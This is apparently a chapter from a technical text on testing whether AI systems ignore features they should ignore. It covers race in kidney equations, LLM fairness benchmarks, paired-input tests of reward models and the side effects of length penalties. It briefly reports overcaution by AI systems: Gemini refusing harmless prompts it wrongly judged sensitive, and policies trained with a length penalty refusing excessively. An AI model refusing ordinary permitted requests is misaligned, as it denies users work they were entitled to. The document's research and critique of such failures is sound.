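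The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* (2022) set out how Black candidates could recover lost waiting time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had done so, gaining a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study period.

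The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. If all of these transplants would otherwise have gone to other candidates, those candidates' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. Instead, their rate rose by an estimated 0.6 per 1,000, a change that was not statistically significant.

This looks like a clear case of a wrongly kept feature, but the term was there for a reason. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants with the same measured kidney function. When the developers of one of the equations compared estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people, these were the median errors, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size:

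| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the race term from the kidney function equation without refitting it nearly doubled the size of the error for Black participants and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation without the term spread the error over both groups. Williams objects to this change in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023). He argues that the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for people with the same measured kidney function, and notes that the refitted equation is projected to remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney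 disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, might resolve the dispute. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race had no bearing on the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. The last row shows that with both substances and no race term, the difference in error between the groups is about 3, roughly what it was with creatinine and race, so race had been a proxy for something that a second blood test could largely measure.

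The kidney and breast cancer models therefore don't support a general rule about whether to use race. The race term carried some information in both. In the kidney equation, it made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed their treatment, even though a better measurement was available. In the breast cancer model, it brought predictions into line with actual outcomes, and without it the model would flag fewer of the Black women who went on to develop advanced cancer.

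### Language models that see no difference

Most tests of fairness in language models count any difference in how a model treats groups as unfair. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found this in 32 of the 37 tests they reviewed. They built eight new tests with 16,000 multiple-choice questions in total. Half the questions require the model to distinguish between groups, and half require it to treat them equally.

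Four of the eight scenarios are factual: the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law, and grounds for asylum. One legal question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear. The shop can forbid a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. An employer can therefore break the law by applying a neutral-sounding rule identically to everyone.

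The right answers in the other four scenarios depend on values. The questions cover which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, whether an occupation should try to recruit more of some group, and who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each set of questions and accept that people may reject it. Someone who opposes affirmative action would count some of the "wrong" answers as right, so a low score here shows disagreement with the test's values, but not necessarily that the system wrongly ignored a feature.

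*Difference awareness* is the share of questions with a real difference between groups on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is A/(A + D), where A is the number of those correct picks and D is the number of times the model picks a group when it should treat both alike. A model that picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly picks a group on 400 of 1,000 questions where it should treat both alike, scores 0.6 on both measures.

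Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores of at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also tried four prompts that other teams had proposed for reducing bias, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. On three of the larger models, these lowered difference awareness in nearly every scenario, most of all in those that depend on values. Some of this decline comes from models following the prompt as written. One prompt says that taking any protected characteristic into account is illegal, so a model that follows it has to answer that there is no difference. The effect on factual questions is more worrying. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation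 would, after such a prompt, say that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception to this decline, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to grant that one group had a claim than to deny both.

By contrast, prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness on the value-based questions but generally lowered contextual awareness. If the model in the example went from 600 to 800 correct picks and from 400 to 700 mistaken ones, its difference awareness would rise to 0.80 and its contextual awareness would fall to 0.53. A general instruction changes how often a model distinguishes between groups, but doesn't help it identify when it should.

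### Gemini's images of people

Google made a similar mistake in a public product. In February 2024, users of its Gemini chatbot found that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to depict white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts it wrongly treated as sensitive.

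The historical images are a scope error. In effect, the tuning treated the setting of a picture as irrelevant to who should appear in it. That works for football players or someone walking a dog, but not for soldiers of a particular army in a particular decade. The refusals look more like a wrongly kept feature, if mentioning a group made a harmless request seem sensitive. Raghavan says that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group, but doesn't describe the tuning in enough detail to show how either fault arose.

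Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on the Thursday of that week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Raghavan promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before it returned. Related behaviour persisted in Gemini's text answers. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed. This was a single conversation, and the instruction about stereotypes probably influenced the answer.

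### The case for blindness

The law is the most immediate reason to ignore group membership. US federal law generally prohibits discrimination by race, sex or religion, so a company can break the law by using these features even if they make its model more accurate. There are exceptions, such as when a synagogue hires someone to plan its policies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent US law has moved towards ignoring group membership, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard's admissions policy. But they argue that this doesn't necessarily rule out algorithms that consider groups.

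Permission to use race when it is relevant is also open to misuse, because somebody has to decide when it is relevant. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that medical formulas that adjust for race may direct more attention and resources to white patients. The race term in the kidney formula did this for years, although it was meant to make the formula more accurate. A strict ban is also easier to enforce, because an auditor can test pairs of inputs that differ only in the stated group and see whether the output changes. Enforcing a conditional rule requires agreement about which differences are legitimate.

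Adding race can even make predictions worse if the training data are biased. University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* reports that Black patients are less likely than white patients to receive tests for severe disease, so the data record some sick patients as healthy. Suppose 10% of each of two equally large groups are ill, but doctors detect 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. A model given group membership estimates risks of 9% and 6%. A model without it estimates 7.5% for everyone, which is too low but closer to the truth for group B. The same averaging did harm in the screening example, but it helps group B here because the recorded difference between the groups is false.

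The group labels may be unreliable. In the study behind an early kidney equation, staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably from skin colour, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. A patient near the transplant threshold could lose waiting time because of how someone had recorded their ethnicity.

The designer may also want equal treatment, in which case the true reward includes more than accuracy. Some differences between groups are accurate, but few people would want a system to act on them. For example, a model that offers lung cancer screening to those with the most years of life to gain will tend to offer less to a group with a shorter life expectancy, even if past disadvantage is the cause. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examines a rule that recalculates minority patients' life expectancy as if they were white and uses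 the higher of the two estimates. The rule uses race, but never to lower a minority patient's predicted life expectancy. Kerlikowske and colleagues cite a study in which removing race from a lung cancer model made more Hispanic and Asian people, but fewer Black people, eligible for screening.

A designer who insists on equal treatment can still decide who bears the burden. In the screening example, lowering the blind model's threshold from 7% to 6% treats everyone alike and reaches group B. It also adds 1,000 screenings in group A, where the risk is below the original threshold, though these would reach 50 people who will develop cancer. Somebody has to compare predicted and actual risk in each group to find out that the threshold needs to change, so the people checking the model need to know group membership even though the model never needs it as an input.

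## Testing a declared irrelevance with paired inputs

A tester checks a declared irrelevance by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. This requires *paired inputs*, which differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature under test. The designer must first write down the declaration in a form that a test could contradict.

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' messages. The rule "The patient's sex is irrelevant" is too vague to test, and it is false for questions about cancer screening. A testable version is "Changing the patient's stated sex does not change the advice on booking, moving or cancelling an appointment." This version specifies the feature, the output that should stay the same and the contexts where the rule holds. It also helps the tester find contexts where changing the stated sex should change the advice.

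Writing the rule down can show that the feature matters after all. Fein and colleagues did this for hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". For a reward model that is capable of the task, they require

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge may lower the score of a right answer and raise that of a wrong one, so declaring that hedging makes no difference would have been wrong. All five models tested broke this rule, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge.

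### Pairs that should get the same output

The first test changes the feature within the declared scope and checks that the output stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models this way, using 28 changes that ranged from typos and extra spaces to full paraphrases. Some changes, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of an answer, could justifiably lower its score, so the study usually altered both answers in a pair and checked only whether the model still ranked the better one higher.

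In the maths questions, every right answer gave its result in a box and every wrong answer gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. As with the coin in CoinRun, testing on the original questions could not have revealed this reliance on format. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the best on the original questions was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes that hardly affected the rankings still altered the scores drastically, which could make training on those scores unstable.

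*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive measure, the model's confidence in the better answer. If that answer scores g higher than the other, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Rewording that cuts the gap from 2.0 to 0.5 leaves the ranking intact but lowers confidence from 88% to 62%. Zang and colleagues calculate how far confidence fell for each pair. They then flip the signs of these differences at random many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the real one. They also correct for the number of tests, because 26 models and ten changes make 260 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 13 would raise a false alarm even if no model had a problem.

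Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both altered prompts and altered answers. But in their table of results for chat prompts, only 15 models have significant falls for both. Seven have significant falls only for altered answers, and four have none.

A model can pass this test without being invariant, because the test detects only a fall in average confidence. If rewording raises confidence by 0.3 in half the pairs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average change is zero and the model passes, even though it violated invariance in every pair. A model also passes if its confidence consistently rises. Skywork-Llama-8B became more confident by about half a standard deviation when the answers gained headings, lists and detail. A designer who declared style irrelevant would want to count rises as well as falls.

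### Pairs that should get different outputs

A reward model that gives every answer five points passes any invariance test, because its score never changes. Similarly, a clinic's chatbot that never uses the patient's sex passes a test that varies sex in booking requests, but it also gives everyone the same screening advice, even when the advice should differ by sex. A second test therefore uses pairs of inputs in which the feature should matter, and the system passes only if its output changes in the right direction.

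In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on two open models that score the steps of maths solutions. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept the solution but replaced the question with an unrelated one, the Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model penalized some solutions heavily but still gave many others high scores. The Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall.

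The Qwen model's failure on the swapped questions is partly excusable because its developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to another problem may not contain one. But a designer who uses the model to reward answers still needs its score to fall when the solution doesn't match the question.

The consistency-trained models that Gupta and colleagues studied would also do well on the first test and badly on the second, because correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones did.

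The size of the fall is not enough to choose between models, as Wu and colleagues' own remedy shows. They trained a reward model with a penalty, similar to the soft mask for robots, on the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained without the penalty.

| Type of prompt | No penalty: original → altered | With penalty: original → altered |
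|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made accuracy fall less in every row. On safety prompts, though, the penalized model was less accurate both before and after the changes. Its accuracy fell by about six points, compared with about nine for the unpenalized model, so someone who compared only the falls would pick the worse model for safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalized model did worse on these prompts because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

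*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar split among models that judge how well a robot carried out an instruction. Some give stable judgments when the instruction is reworded but are systematically miscalibrated, while others are more accurate on average but less stable.

### Making a pair that differs in only one feature

Changing "Mr" to "Ms" in a message about an appointment gives a pair of inputs that differ in nothing else. Length is much harder to isolate, since changing it usually changes the content too. Wu and colleagues avoid this in one of their changes by adding an empty phrase, such as "and true is true", five times. But real answers don't look like that, so the result may not apply to ordinary padding.

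Automatic rewriting gives more natural pairs but less control over what changes. Zang and colleagues' test is meant to preserve an answer's meaning, yet they describe synonym substitution and translation as changes to its "semantic core". Translation can also make answers less useful. If a user writes in English and both answers are translated into another language, both are less useful to that user, and a smaller gap between their scores may be justified.

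Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that rewriting is imperfect and try to cancel the errors. A language model that is supposed to change only a review's sentiment will often correct its typos as well. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, for example from positive to negative and back to positive, and compare only the two rewrites. Neither contains the original typos, so typos can't affect the comparison. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

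r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)

and for a text that starts without it, the order is reversed. RATE averages these differences over many texts.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues planted typos in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. A sensible reward model should penalize typos and give no weight to the first letter. They print two reviews with their scores:

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of a vowel, from one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, from two |
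|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Averaged over these two reviews, beginning with a vowel seems to lower the score by 1.0 points when estimated from one rewrite and by 0.05 when estimated from two. In the second review, GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" and then into "My ex-girlfriend". The change to "ex-girlfriend" altered the meaning, but it appeared in both rewrites, so its effect largely cancelled out. Over the whole collection, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero.

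Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so they conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also compared FsfairX with an NCSOFT model meant to correct FsfairX's biases. The improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

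Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs roughly $60, but the method's proof assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove content. Suppose the added information raises the reward by 0.4 points and the added words alone raise it by 0.1. The two rewrites differ in both, so RATE gives 0.5. This correctly measures what happens when GPT-4o lengthens an answer, but it doesn't test a declaration that padding is irrelevant. A narrower instruction, such as "add words but no information", would come closer. Somebody would still have to read the rewrites, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging their quality is subjective.

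### Finding features that nobody declared

A paired test needs a named feature, so the tester also needs a way to find features that are missing from the list. One approach is to label many texts and see which labels predict the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

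r(text) = baseline for the prompt + Σ βₖ · (1 if the text has feature k, otherwise 0)

where βₖ estimates how many points feature k adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Training a reward model on this dataset changed the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09. The estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquent texts still scored higher. If a designer had declared eloquence irrelevant, that result would be a good reason to build pairs for it.

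Revel and colleagues also rewrote 1% of the dataset in a different tone. The model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in positive tone were the only significant predictor of the new disagreements. They acknowledge that their method doesn't systematically find new unwanted features. It also drops any feature if the others predict more than 80% of its variation, so it may leave out a close stand-in for a feature the designer has already corrected.

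*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features without starting from a list of them. Each answer is turned into an embedding, a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and one answer's embedding is subtracted from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, using about four for each pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words from examples, and a regression estimates how much a feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held fixed.

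In data from the public comparison site LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and people often chose an unsafe answer instead. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 such comparisons, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%, without losing other abilities.

Another dataset could lead to a scope error. Emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the people judging the answers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could also penalize sustainability in prompts where it is important, even though nobody had declared anything about it.

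These results are correlations, so they suggest features to test with pairs but don't replace the tests. The features also account for only about two thirds of the predictive power of an ordinary reward model. Like a mask learned from demonstrations, the method can't detect the effect of something that never varies. Because it estimates one effect per feature for a whole dataset, it would also show no effect for a feature that people like in half the contexts and dislike equally in the other half.

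### Asking users whether a feature matters

Once a tester has found a feature, somebody has to decide whether it should make a difference. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked users of simulated robots to make this decision. In a pilot study, five people watched a robot fail and tried to pick out the features that mattered, but none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people also saw what the robot would have done if one thing, such as an object's colour, had been different, and this made them significantly better at identifying the cause of the failure.

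The participants also said whether the feature should matter for the task. When it did matter, they recognized this 79% of the time. The 21% error rate is serious because the method trains the robot to ignore whatever the user calls irrelevant. The researchers assigned the goals, so the study doesn't show how well people judge their own preferences.

People who use chatbots may not mention the features that affect their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people who had stated how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. The survey did not cover length, formatting or refusals, but these features were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did cover. Concrete comments were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers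 gave length less weight in their ratings and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Asking about a specific feature, ideally with a pair of answers to look at, is therefore likely to be more useful than asking about general priorities.

People can also list too many features as relevant. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that the participants with the most stable answers used very few features in their decisions but reported relatively more as relevant. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* infers preferences from what people leave out. If someone says they like a mushroom because of its colour and shape, they probably don't care about its weight. But an omission reveals little about a feature the person never considered, such as formatting.

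### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the clinic's tester draws 300 booking messages at random, changes the patient's sex in each one, and finds that the advice never changes. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding no failures in 300 independent pairs is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 pairs would be 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n pairs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so the tester would need about 3,000 pairs to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 pairs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

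The pairs must be independent. If the tester wrote 30 messages and made ten small variations of each, and the variations of a message always pass or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to messages like those in the sample. Suppose the designer wrongly extends the rule to all messages, and one message in 1,000 asks about screening. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no screening messages. A larger sample would include some but wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the test counts identical advice as a pass. With 300,000 pairs, a chatbot that ignores sex would wrongly pass about 300 times on screening questions. At 10,000 messages a day, about ten patients could get the wrong advice daily from a system with a perfect test result.

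The tester can find the error only by sampling screening messages separately and checking that the advice changes where it should. If 300 such pairs produce no failures, the 1% limit holds for that context too. Testing more contexts requires more pairs in each, because with 20 independent tests, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 600 pairs per context, or 12,000 in total.

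### What the pairs leave out

Even a long list of features leaves out combinations. Twenty features form 190 combinations of two and 1,140 of three, and tests of single features don't always predict a combination's effect. In Zang and colleagues' results for FsfairX, translating the answers lowered confidence by 0.55 standard deviations, while adding structure had almost no effect. Doing both lowered it by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

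The list is also likely to be incomplete. Fein and colleagues measured several known biases in reward models and found new ones. The models were sensitive to the order of answers and to how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. Nobody would have built pairs to test these features without first suspecting that they mattered.

A test sample can miss contexts because nobody thought of them or because they didn't exist when the tester drew it. Training against a reward model can create new contexts, since the policy may start to produce responses unlike any in a fixed test set. New contexts can also arise from changes outside the system. If the clinic later lets patients book breast screening through the chatbot, some booking advice should depend on the patient's sex, but all 300 old pairs will still pass.

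## Testing what training does with a corrected reward

Designers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of examples, the *audit distribution*. During training, the policy writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy shifts towards whatever scores highest. The answers it then gives form the *policy-induced distribution*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the audit distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the policy-induced one. The reward model also has to be reliable on the kinds of answer that training favours.

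Scores on fixed examples do carry some information. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict results in *best-of-N* selection, where a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The result of reinforcement learning also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much policies improved in training. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted that improvement much better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reason in words before scoring were more accurate on fixed data than judges that don't, but the order often reversed once policies were trained against both kinds.

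These studies compare whole reward models, but a designer who has just corrected one feature only needs to find out whether the correction helped.

### How a correction can pass by construction

Lamparth and colleagues begin by measuring how much a reward depends on each feature. On the audit distribution, they approximate the reward by a weighted sum,

r(x) ≈ g₁f₁(x) + … + gₖfₖ(x)

where each f is a feature, such as length or stated confidence, and the weights minimize the average squared error. The weight gᵢ is the reward's *linear reliance* on feature i. The basic correction subtracts that feature's term:

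r′(x) = r(x) − gᵢfᵢ(x)

If the reward relies on length at 0.02 points per word, the correction subtracts 4 points from a 200-word answer. Refitting the weighted sum on the same examples then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so looking for leftover length bias in those examples only checks the arithmetic. The length penalty described earlier has the same form, but the designer picks its weight by hand. Calibration and projection reduce the same reliance less directly.

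Subtracting one feature's effect from the reward can still change other features of a policy's answers, because the features are correlated. Suppose a chatbot isn't sure when a bridge opened. It can answer "1912", or it can spend 40 more tokens explaining its doubts. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the longer answer's reward by 3.2 points. Even if the reward model had scored the careful answer 3 points higher, training now favours the short one. The policy's answers then become more confident as well as shorter, although the designer only asked for shorter ones.

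### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on how the average true reward changes and on whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
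|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The right-hand column includes any change, even a welcome one. If a length penalty raised the true reward and also made answers less sycophantic, this scheme would class the penalty as a success with side effects. A designer will usually want to know the direction of the change too.

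The outcome can also depend on which examples the designer used to calculate the correction. In one simulation, the reward included the square of the corrected feature. Moving that feature's average in the audit distribution changed the estimated reliance from +1.0 to −1.4. The first estimate led to harmful substitution and the second to success with side effects.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

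Lamparth and colleagues produced a case of substitution in ordinary language-model training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models from the maths experiment on verbosity. The training reward was

r′(x) = r(x) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. A run lasted 600 steps of GRPO, which here compared four answers to each prompt. The researchers then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on open factual questions (TriviaQA), where the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

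| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but at λ = 8 the model also got far more open questions wrong, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A designer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems and called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

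By the definitions above, this is harmful substitution, because confidence rose and accuracy fell. How it happened is less clear. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. The fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and the rise in confidence for only 4. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, and that a length penalty removes the hedging that would have kept confidence down. They didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The pressure to be brief may instead have directly damaged the model's answers to open questions, with slightly higher confidence as a by-product. They also didn't measure whether the penalized model refused more often, though they think it probably didn't.

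The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The penalty was also severe, at 8 points per 100 tokens. The earlier tests' penalty of 0.001 per character deducts roughly 0.45 points per 100 tokens, assuming about 75 words per 100 tokens. The comparison is rough because reward models use different scales, but the experiment shows what a strong penalty can do and provides little evidence about mild ones.

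Another study found a different side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other models with another reward model. GPT-4 still judged that the policies got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusals, which the study showed in examples but didn't measure. A designer therefore can't assume that confidence is the feature to monitor.

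### A correlation near zero that hid a new bias

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection. Lamparth and Fein had both worked on projection, so this was partly a test of their own method. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and the test recorded which answer each of five reward models gave the highest score, with and without each correction. The prompts were 512 general ones from AlpacaEval and 807 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

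Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those answers.

A small invented example shows how the two can differ. One prompt asks for a short explanation and the other for an essay. The reward model scores essays higher, but length doesn't affect its scores within either prompt.

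| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after subtracting 2 points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 100 | 7 | 5 |
| Explanation | 200 | 7 | 3 |
| Essay | 300 | 12 | 6 |
| Essay | 400 | 12 | 4 |

Across the four original scores, the correlation with length is 0.89, and the best-fit line rises by 2 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line reduces the correlation to zero, but it also creates a bias, because the shorter answer now scores higher on both prompts.

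Something similar happened with the real reward models. The table gives the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare each correction's choices with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
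|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration left all four newer models with a preference for shorter answers, and in three of them the new correlation with length was larger than the original. On the maths problems it had the opposite effect, leaving all five models with a preference for longer answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. Projection brought the correlation closer to zero for every model on AlpacaEval and improved the choices of four.

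The correlation within prompts is a better check than the pooled one, but it doesn't predict the outcome either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended up with the strongest bias against length and still chose slightly better answers. Projection almost eliminated AllenAI-Llama-8B's length bias, yet its choices worsened more than any other model's. Most of these differences are small, and the win rate partly depends on length. The retest also used calibration at a single untuned strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution.

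### Why no score on fixed examples is enough

A better benchmark wouldn't solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can lead to success, success with side effects, substitution or overcorrection while every possible score on the audit distribution stays the same. They vary only the starting policy and hold fixed the audit distribution, the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the list of features and the strength of optimization.

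The proof needs just three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The proxy reward is their sum, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the correction removes length. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy then gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

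where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the starting policy's answers, and β is 1. Rewarding length by one point per unit then raises average length by 1, and raises the average of any other feature by its correlation with length. Taking length out of the reward undoes those shifts.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
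|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so that confidence falls. The argument is the same.)

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate and less confident. Rewarding length therefore raised accuracy and held confidence down, and correcting the reward reverses both effects. The designer can't detect this from the audit distribution, because in the proof its three features are uncorrelated whichever policy the designer plans to train.

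The designer needs to know how length, confidence and accuracy correlate in the answers of the policy that will be trained. The audit examples didn't come from that policy, so knowing the true reward of every example wouldn't help. It would only show the designer which examples are good, which is the same in all four rows.

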